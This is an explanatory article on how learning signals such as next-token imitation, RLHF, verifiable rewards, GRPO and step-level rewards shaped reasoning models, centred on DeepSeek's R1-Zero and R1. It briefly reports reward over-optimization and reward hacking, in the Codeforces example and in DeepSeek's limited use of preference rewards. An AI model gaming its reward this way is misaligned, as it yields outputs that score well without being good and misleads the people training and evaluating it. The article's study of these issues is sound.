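# The role of the learning signal in recent progress in AI reasoning

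## What is a learning signal, and how does it change a model?

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those estimates. A learning signal is the information that determines which outputs training makes more likely and which it makes less likely. For most of the history of language models, that information came from text people had written. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also learn from scores on their own attempts at problems. These models have improved quickly since late 2024, and many researchers credit the change of signal with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Others credit stronger starting models, more computing power, better data or longer answers.

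### Imitating text

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, it uses the text so far in a document to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. This learning signal is plentiful because a document of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand targets, and nobody has to label them. The signal doesn't depend on whether the text is correct, so a flawed proof changes the parameters in the same way as a sound one.

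This stage produces a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a question it is given. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and recorded how often each model answered the question rather than continuing the text. When the questions came without any framing, DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the lowest answering rate, while three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers mixed questions and answers into the pre-training text. If so, the models called "base models" are quite different starting points for further training.

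Supervised fine-tuning turns a base model into one that answers reliably. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token training on them. The text is more carefully selected than in pretraining, but the signal still works by making what someone wrote more likely.

Researchers used prompting to get models to work through problems in writing before anyone trained reasoning models at scale. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the term "chain of thought" for a series of intermediate reasoning steps. Its method puts a few worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the method raised accuracy from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Reasoning models instead learn during training to write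 good chains of thought without examples in the prompt.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, something gives it a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This requires only a judgement of the model's output, not an example answer to imitate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first form of reinforcement learning widely used for language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the "reward model") learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. The method suits questions where clarity and helpfulness matter and no single answer is correct. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost.

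Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. If the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the check extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the check runs the model's code against unit tests, which compare its output with known results. Lambert, who was part of the project that coined the term, recalls that the group first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards. But many different programs can pass the same tests, so a task can be checkable without having one true answer. A verifier is whatever does the scoring, whether a program or a model acting as judge.

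Reinforcement learning uses similar arithmetic to imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from DeepSeek, fits both into one formula. For each token in a training text, both methods compute the change in parameters that would make the token more likely, then multiply that change by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, which makes the token less likely. The methods also differ in who wrote the text, which is a person or another model in supervised fine-tuning and the model being trained in reinforcement learning.

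Rejection sampling fine-tuning falls between imitation and reinforcement learning. A model writes several attempts, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the model is trained to imitate the rest. DeepSeek compared such methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Taking attempts from the current model instead of a frozen earlier copy gave similar results at first and clearly better results later, as the two copies drifted apart. A method that also made bad attempts less likely did better still, but it used graded scores from a reward model instead of simply marking attempts right or wrong. The gain could therefore come from making bad attempts less likely, from the grading, or from both.

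RLVR can reuse a problem many times because the model writes new attempts each time, so the training text keeps changing. Lambert contrasts ordinary instruction tuning, which passes over its data once or twice, with RLVR runs that revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

### One update of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) beat the other methods in DeepSeek's comparison. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, and DeepSeek later used it for its reasoning model R1. GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an extra "value" model to predict how much reward to expect partway through an answer. The value model is typically about as large as the main one. GRPO drops it and compares attempts at the same problem with each other. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves memory because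 GRPO needs two sets of model weights instead of PPO's three.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem.

1. **Sample.** The model writes eight complete answers, reasoning included, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the answers differ. Eight is a small group: DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.
2. **Score.** The verifier gives each correct attempt 1 and each wrong attempt 0. Say that two are correct.
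3. **Subtract the mean.** The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. A correct attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong attempt 0.25 below.
4. **Divide by the standard deviation.** The population standard deviation of two ones and six zeros is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. The correct attempts end up at +1.73 and the wrong ones at −0.58.
5. **Update.** Training makes every token of the two correct attempts more likely and every token of the six wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.
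6. **Clip.** A limit stops the update from moving the probability of any token too far at once.

The number from the fourth step is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an attempt did than its group. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with rewards *r*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - m)^2}$$

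Here *m* is the group's mean reward and *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Advantages depend only on how the rewards compare with one another. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes rewards of +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. These would give exactly the same advantages in the example, because the subtraction removes the shift and the division removes the change of scale.

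The fifth step is crude. The verifier judged only the final answer, so GRPO applies the same number to every token in the attempt. If forty sound lines are followed by an error that makes the answer wrong, the update lowers the probability of the sound lines too. If a muddled argument reaches the right answer by luck, the update makes that argument more likely. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit is called credit assignment, and GRPO does not do this when the reward depends only on the result.

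It works anyway, to the extent that it does, because the attempts have text in common. If all eight attempts open with the same sentence, the two correct ones push that sentence up by 1.73 each and the six wrong ones push it down by 0.58 each, so the pushes cancel (ignoring an adjustment for length). Only the differences between the correct and wrong attempts are left to affect the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general form of this. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem points from the average wrong attempt towards the average correct attempt, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This contrast is noisy with eight attempts per problem, but over many problems and training steps, habits that go with correct answers become more common.

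### Clipping, and keeping the model close to where it was

Sampling long answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts; *DAPO* reports 16. After the first update, the model differs from the one that wrote the attempts, and the scores become a less reliable guide to what it would do now. GRPO limits this problem with clipping, a method taken from PPO. For each token, the algorithm tracks the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, which starts at 1. With the common setting of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.2 in a good attempt or falls below 0.8 in a bad one.

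The limit is relative, so it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. The rare token can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for the common token is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. An unusual but promising step in the reasoning therefore becomes more likely only slowly, while steps that were already likely can quickly become almost certain. In ByteDance's early runs, the model's attempts at some problems became almost identical. Raising only the upper limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, kept them more varied, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, went from 36% to 38%. This modest gain was measured with one other fix already in place.

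There is no agreed clipping limit. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a limit of 10 for the first round of reinforcement learning on R1, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold. According to the paper, a tight limit cuts off the update for many tokens and hurts performance, while a loose one risks instability. Clipping has no effect when developers make a single update per batch, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*, because every ratio is still 1.

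The original GRPO has a second limit on how much the model changes, a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model (papers call it the KL term). RLHF needs the penalty because a reward model is accurate only for the kind of text it was trained on, and a model that drifts too far can start producing other kinds. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based check doesn't have this limitation, and they drop the penalty. *DAPO* drops it too, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

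### When the whole group agrees

The size of the advantages depends on how the group splits. For a group of eight the formula gives:

| Correct attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | none |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
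| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | – |

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are correct, each reward equals the mean. Subtracting the mean leaves zero, so the rewards produce no update. The model therefore learns nothing from problems that are far too hard for it or that it has already mastered. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the penalty on divergence, where developers keep it, still applies.

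Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common in practice. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is unanimous with probability *p*<sup>G</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems whose makers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 tries. They found that 44% of the problems would yield no update with groups of eight, and 17% would yield none with groups of 64. These figures describe one fairly weak model at one moment, and the share changes as training proceeds.

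*DAPO* discards unanimous groups and samples more problems until the batch is full of mixed ones. This was the last of several changes that ByteDance and Tsinghua added to plain GRPO, and it raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any of them. They added the changes one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order. Still, the data, checker and starting model stayed the same, so how training uses a signal can matter a good deal even when the signal doesn't change.

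The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. It raises the advantages in lopsided groups, giving more weight to very easy and very hard problems, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division as well as GRPO's division by the length of each attempt, which softens the penalty per token on long wrong answers. In Bay and Yearick's result, the group's multiplier peaks at an even split with or without the division by the standard deviation, which only flattens the peak. With the division, a group split 7–1 gets 66% of the weight of an even split; without it, 44%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further than Liu and colleagues and describes standard GRPO as giving the most weight to problems where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. That is true of the single odd attempt in a 7–1 group, which has an advantage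 of 2.65, but not of the group's multiplier.

Whether the extra weight on hard problems is a fault depends on what the developer wants. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division. But the simulation used a separate adjustable probability for each problem in place of a language model. Learning on one problem did not affect the others, so the result illustrates the formula but is weak evidence about real training.

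### One attempt or many: pass@1 and pass@k

A model's answers to the same problem can vary, so one number doesn't fully describe its ability on a set of problems. Pass@1, or average accuracy, is the share of problems the model solves with one attempt at each, usually averaged over repeated tries to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time therefore has about a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

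Two models can have the same pass@1 but different pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems, and model A solves each of them half the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts per problem, A reaches 99.6% and B stays at 50%. Training that turned A into B would leave pass@1 unchanged, but the model could no longer solve the second problem. Training can also raise pass@1 without changing pass@k, if it makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

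Pass@8 is also the probability that a GRPO group of eight attempts contains at least one correct attempt. A group without one has nothing to reinforce. Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never produces a correct answer, because there is no reward to learn from. They therefore used pass@8 to test whether base models were ready for reinforcement learning, and judged that all the models they tested were, with the Qwen2.5 models ahead.

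### Three properties of a signal

GRPO works with any reward, and "what signal did they use?" has at least three answers.

Learning signals differ in how much of a model's output each reward covers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards for the whole result, which arrive only at the last token, from rewards at the end of each reasoning step and rewards at every token. Finer rewards make credit assignment easier if someone or something can judge the individual steps or tokens.

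Learning signals also differ in what does the judging. It may be a program, a person, a stronger model acting as teacher, or the model being trained, for instance when it rewards the answer that most of its own attempts reach. In RLHF, a reward model that has learned to predict people's choices judges in their place.

| Signal | What it judges | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, unit tests | the result | a program |
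| RLHF reward model | the whole response | a model trained on people's choices |
| Step-level reward model | each reasoning step | a model trained on labeled steps |
| A teacher's token probabilities | each token | a stronger model |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | the result | the model itself |

The remaining property is how often the judgement is right, which can't be inferred from either column. Finer judgements aren't necessarily more accurate, and both programs and people make mistakes. Because a program can misread formulas, *DAPO* rewrote its problems to have whole-number answers, for example by asking for *a* + *b* + *c* where the original answer was (*a* + √*b*)/*c*. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are incorrect in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on reasoning steps, though it cites only a discussion on the dataset's code page.

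Writers often use the word "source" to cover what is judged, who or what judges it, and how accurate the judgement is. *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* both use it this way when they call the reward the source of the training signal. *DeepSeekMath* also uses "data source" to mean where the training text comes from. This loose usage makes it harder to interpret a report that one source beat another. Replacing an answer checker with a model that scores each step changes all three properties at once, so any of them could explain a rise in benchmark accuracy. Reversing a fixed share of the checker's verdicts at random is a much cleaner experiment, since it changes only how often the judgement is right. Even then, Pan and colleagues warn that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the choice of algorithm, the training problems and the way the model samples its attempts.

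## Why is the learning signal said to have driven recent progress?

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and nearly every other major developer has since released its own. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews each year's progress in language models, treats "reasoning", "inference-scaling" and RLVR as three names for this change, though inference scaling means using more computation for each answer and RLVR is a training method. A model could improve through either, so anyone who credits the learning signal has to explain why the training mattered.

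Willison's favourite explanation comes from *2025 LLM Year in Review* by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI (Karpathy, 2025). According to Karpathy, all the laboratories started 2025 with the same recipe of pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF, and during the year RLVR became "the de facto new major stage". He writes that models trained on mathematics and programming puzzles with automatic checks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth to work things out. He thinks the older methods could hardly have produced these strategies, because nobody knows which chain of thought would suit a language model best, so the model has to find what works for it.

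### What imitation and preference models lack

DeepSeek made a similar argument when it published its reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that worked solutions are slow to collect and pass on human biases. They also argue that a model trained to copy human solutions can't do better than those solutions. This limit is less strict than it sounds, since a model that imitates many people can combine more knowledge than any one of them had.

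According to the paper's supplement, human-written solutions also often leave out reflection and verification. A textbook proof, for example, shows the approach that worked and omits the failed attempts. A model that imitates such proofs sees few examples of someone noticing a mistake and going back.

Silver and Sutton (2025), both well known for their work on reinforcement learning, extend the argument to AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit", though they give no figures. They also argue that human data can't contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because nobody has discovered them yet. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, which software can check. AlphaProof began with about 100,000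 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with the proof checker. It was the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also see human judgement as a limit on what AI can learn. An expert who scores ideas before anyone has tried them can reward only those that already look good. Silver and Sutton therefore prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. People can still supply these rewards. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, unlike an expert who predicts from the recipe that the cake will be good.

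An answer key for mathematics only partly fits what Silver and Sutton want. It doesn't contain anyone's opinion of the model's reasoning, but people usually worked out the answers, so it can't reward the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Proof checkers come closer because they can accept a proof that no person has found.

RLHF is also prone to over-optimization, because training reinforces even the outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake. DeepSeek observed this when it trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness. Over about 700 training steps, the reward went up while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of this problem and because they need retraining, which takes a lot of resources.

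The Codeforces result supports a narrower conclusion than the one DeepSeek drew. The helpfulness model had learned from comparisons on questions that didn't involve reasoning, so the falling scores show only that this model was a poor guide to programming. A reward model trained to judge reasoning might be more reliable.

### The appeal of a cheap check

A rule that compares the final answer with a key doesn't have a reward model's learned biases, and it takes very little compute. Jason Wei, the first author of the chain-of-thought paper, turned this advantage into a general prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as adding them. Some proposals are much harder to check than to make, such as a diet that takes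 a minute to invent but would take years to test on people.

Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and thorough tests make a programming problem quick to check.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He goes on to predict that AI will solve every task that has a solution and is easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

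- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

A competition problem with an answer key has all of these properties except the last, and Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded score. He thinks the properties matter because a neural network learns most when training can make many updates that each carry a lot of information. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero shows the scale that automatic checks allow. Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, the checks scored about 5.3 million attempts in roughly 198 hours, or about seven per second.

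Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This leaves almost no hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so benchmark results can't show that AI improves more slowly on such tasks.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for the best solution to a single problem, such as the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. He describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check. It is good evidence that a reliable check helps a search, but searching for one solution is different from training a model to do better on problems it hasn't seen.

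### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Much of the case for the new signal rests on one experiment, reported in the R1 paper. Karpathy cites the paper for examples of the strategies he describes, and Silver and Sutton quote it in support of learning from experience. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

DeepSeek designed R1-Zero to find out how far reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning without worked solutions. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers, without suggesting how to reason.

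The reward had two parts with equal weight:

- **Accuracy.** An automatic check rewarded correct final answers and, for programming, code that passed its test cases.
- **Format.** The model earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

Guo and colleagues write that the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. This omits a second reward, for format, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

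DeepSeek did not at first disclose the training problems, so *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, described them as coming from "unknown sources". The supplement to the *Nature* paper later listed about 80,000 reasoning problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

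The list may not cover everything R1-Zero trained on. DeepSeek used 32 problems in each of the 10,400 steps and reports that this came to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a dataset of about 208,000 problems.

Each of the 16 attempts at a problem could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit DeepSeek doubled after 8,200 steps. Training took a little over eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and excluding the cost of training the base model.

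### What R1-Zero achieved

The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though the first preprint, from January 2025, gave the final figure as 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

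The supplement also compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model and went through conventional supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later built R1, a more polished model.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese high-school olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
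| Codeforces (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical programming) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The size of R1-Zero's improvement on AIME depends on which model it is compared with. It scored 62 points above its base model but only 39 points above DeepSeek-V3. Some of the gain over the base model may therefore reflect skills that conventional training also provides, such as answering the question at all.

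The starting score also depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38% when they gave it only the question and 0% when they used DeepSeek's prompt for R1-Zero. If training started with that prompt, part of the apparent gain in ability would come from recovering what the model could already do without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, answered more questions with this prompt than without it. Still, its score of 15.6% comes from a single prompt and may understate what it could do.

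Contamination is another possible explanation for high scores. The base model's training data ran to July 2024, several months after the AIME 2024 competition. DeepSeek removed text that shared any ten-word sequence with a test problem or its solution, including about six million documents in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. Two results suggest that memorized answers don't account for most of the gain. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, which took place after the training data ended, and R1 solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which took place after R1 was trained.

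### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, and used several learning signals to do it:

1. **Fine-tuning on rewritten attempts.** DeepSeek collected correct attempts from R1-Zero on thousands of problems. Human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the results. This intermediate model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024.
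2. **Reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek used the same kind of automatic checks as before and added a reward for keeping to one language. The AIME score rose to 74.0%.
3. **Fine-tuning on a larger set.** DeepSeek sampled new attempts from this model and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base again. The AIME score was now 78.1%.
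4. **More reinforcement learning.** This stage combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. AIME rose slightly to 79.8%, while AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

R1 roughly matched o1, which had scored 79.2% on AIME 2024 according to OpenAI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning, scored 9.3%. But R1 is poor evidence for what a single simple reward can do, because people and reward models also shaped it. It was therefore the wrong example for VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* to cite as proof that reinforcement learning and a simple reward signal suffice for complex reasoning. R1-Zero comes much closer to showing this, although its base model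 had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. R1's mixture of signals is typical, since reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF alongside RLVR, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it only to imitate, yet the result matched R1-Zero on AIME. Imitation could evidently produce the same level of skill once the right text existed. But that text came from a model trained with automatic checks, so this pipeline still needed the reward to produce good reasoning to imitate.

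### Did the reward teach the model to check its work?

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, although no reward favoured length. Guo and colleagues report that the model increasingly reconsidered its earlier steps and tried alternative approaches. During one attempt at an algebra problem, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training as at the start.

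These figures have at least two weaknesses. DeepSeek reports the number of reflective words rather than their rate per thousand tokens, and longer answers contain more words of every kind. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument.

The timing is also a problem, because the word "wait" was rare until late in training and became much more frequent after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in thinking time "only" to the model's own adaptation, but in describing the training settings they report that the higher limit made both length and accuracy jump.

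Liu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the base model could already do this. In their test on MATH questions, DeepSeek-V3-Base showed a fair amount of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but they found that reflection didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. If so, a rise in reflective language is weak evidence of better reasoning.

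Liu and colleagues also argue that GRPO's division by the length of each answer may cause some of the growth in length. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The push against each token is 0.00058 if the answer has 1,000 tokens and 0.000058 if it has 10,000. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because their tokens get a stronger push. When the team trained with Dr. GRPO, which removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and benchmark performance held up.

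It isn't clear how much of this applies to R1-Zero, because Liu and colleagues take their formula from *DeepSeekMath*, and the version in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. That version treats each answer as a single unit, so it may simplify what DeepSeek's software did. Liu and colleagues also found that several popular implementations of PPO divide by length, though PPO's published formula doesn't.

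DeepSeek accepts part of the objection about the base model. In the supplement, it acknowledges that the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so DeepSeek-V3-Base had already seen many examples of written-out reasoning. Some web pages in the data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the base model propose plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

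To address the suspicion that R1-Zero had merely picked up habits from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1's release. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, and text from o1 can't explain that gain. The experiment doesn't show whether the Qwen model already checked its own work before this training, though, since it could have learned to do so from human writing.

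The starting model matters. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers became longer but also repetitive. Larger models, with between 32 and 671 billion parameters, did improve, and DeepSeek concludes that the base model has to be large enough. But Qwen2-Math-7B improved substantially with only 7 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it specifically on mathematics, so a base model's training data may matter as well as its size.

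### Three different claims

Someone who says that the learning signal drove recent progress could mean any of these:

1. Outcome rewards were sufficient for the jump in reasoning performance.
2. Another source of feedback would have done worse.
3. The easier a task is to check, the faster AI improves at it.

R1-Zero is good evidence that outcome rewards were sufficient, given a strong base model. Its performance rose sharply even though DeepSeek provided no worked solutions after pre-training and no scores for individual steps. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect on a much smaller scale, when 27 hours of training on eight chips raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%. Guo and colleagues, who developed R1-Zero, write that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough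 computing power.

This claim rests on a before-and-after comparison, which measures the effect of the whole training run. During R1-Zero's training, the model also practised a fixed format, wrote longer answers, and saw the same kinds of problem many times. To find out how much of the gain depended on the verifier being right, DeepSeek would have needed a second run with the same model and problems but uninformative rewards.

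Comparing a model before and after training can't show that another source of feedback would have done worse. Testing that requires two runs with the same base model, problems and computing power, but different feedback. The closest comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. But they also differed in their training data, the length of their answers, and the goals of their training, because DeepSeek wanted V3 to be a general assistant. DeepSeek reports that it tried step-level rewards without success, but it gives no scores and warns readers not to conclude that the method can't work.

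R1-Zero beat DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics and lost badly on open-ended answers, which is consistent with the claim about checkability. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on problems with checkable answers, so its weakness elsewhere may reflect a lack of practice. Progress can also be uneven within a checkable field. Tests can check practical programming, yet R1-Zero scored 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, far below DeepSeek-V3. A fair test of Wei's law would compare progress on many tasks that differ in how easy they are to check but have received similar amounts of training, data and investment.

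## Do rewards for each step teach more than a reward for the final answer?

R1-Zero's results did not show whether a different learning signal would have worked better. The alternative researchers have studied longest is a step-level reward, which scores individual reasoning steps, either alone or along with the final answer. Step-level rewards could make it clearer which steps helped or hurt, but in mathematics a trained model usually judges the steps, and it can make errors that checking against an answer key would avoid.

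### A ten-step solution with one mistake

Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps. The first three are sound, the fourth drops a minus sign, and the other six follow correctly from the wrong expression. The final answer is wrong, so the checker gives the attempt a reward of 0. If two of the eight attempts in the group were correct, GRPO gives this one an advantage of −0.58 and makes all ten steps less likely, including the three sound ones.

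A step-level reward can differ from step to step. The table compares three signals for this attempt, using invented success rates. The success rate at any point is the share of new continuations from there that reach the right answer, and progress is how much a step changes that rate. The rate is 40% before the first step.

| Step | Advantage from the outcome | Human label | Success rate after the step | Progress |
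|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | correct | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | −0.58 | correct | 50% | +10 |
| 3 | −0.58 | correct | 60% | +10 |
| 4 | −0.58 | wrong | 5% | −55 |
| 5–9 | −0.58 each | often none | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | −0.58 | often none | 0% | −5 |

The progress column adds up to −40 points, which is the result (0%) minus the chance of success at the start (40%). Measured this way, step-level feedback moves most of the blame to step four without increasing the total blame justified by the final answer.

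### Where step scores come from

A step scorer is a model that scores individual steps (papers call it a process reward model, or PRM). Its developers need examples of good and bad steps, and the most direct way to get them is to ask people. For PRM800K, annotators marked each step as good, neutral or bad, stopping at the first error. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that stopping at the first error leaves out the later steps, where a model may notice a mistake and repair it.

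Scoring steps with sampled continuations avoids the human labour of labelling them. The Math-Shepherd dataset was built by cutting each solution off after each step, having a model finish it several times, and scoring the step by how many continuations reached the right answer. Scoring a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step would take 80 extra partial solutions. The score also measures how useful a step is to a particular model, not whether the step is correct, since a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a right one.

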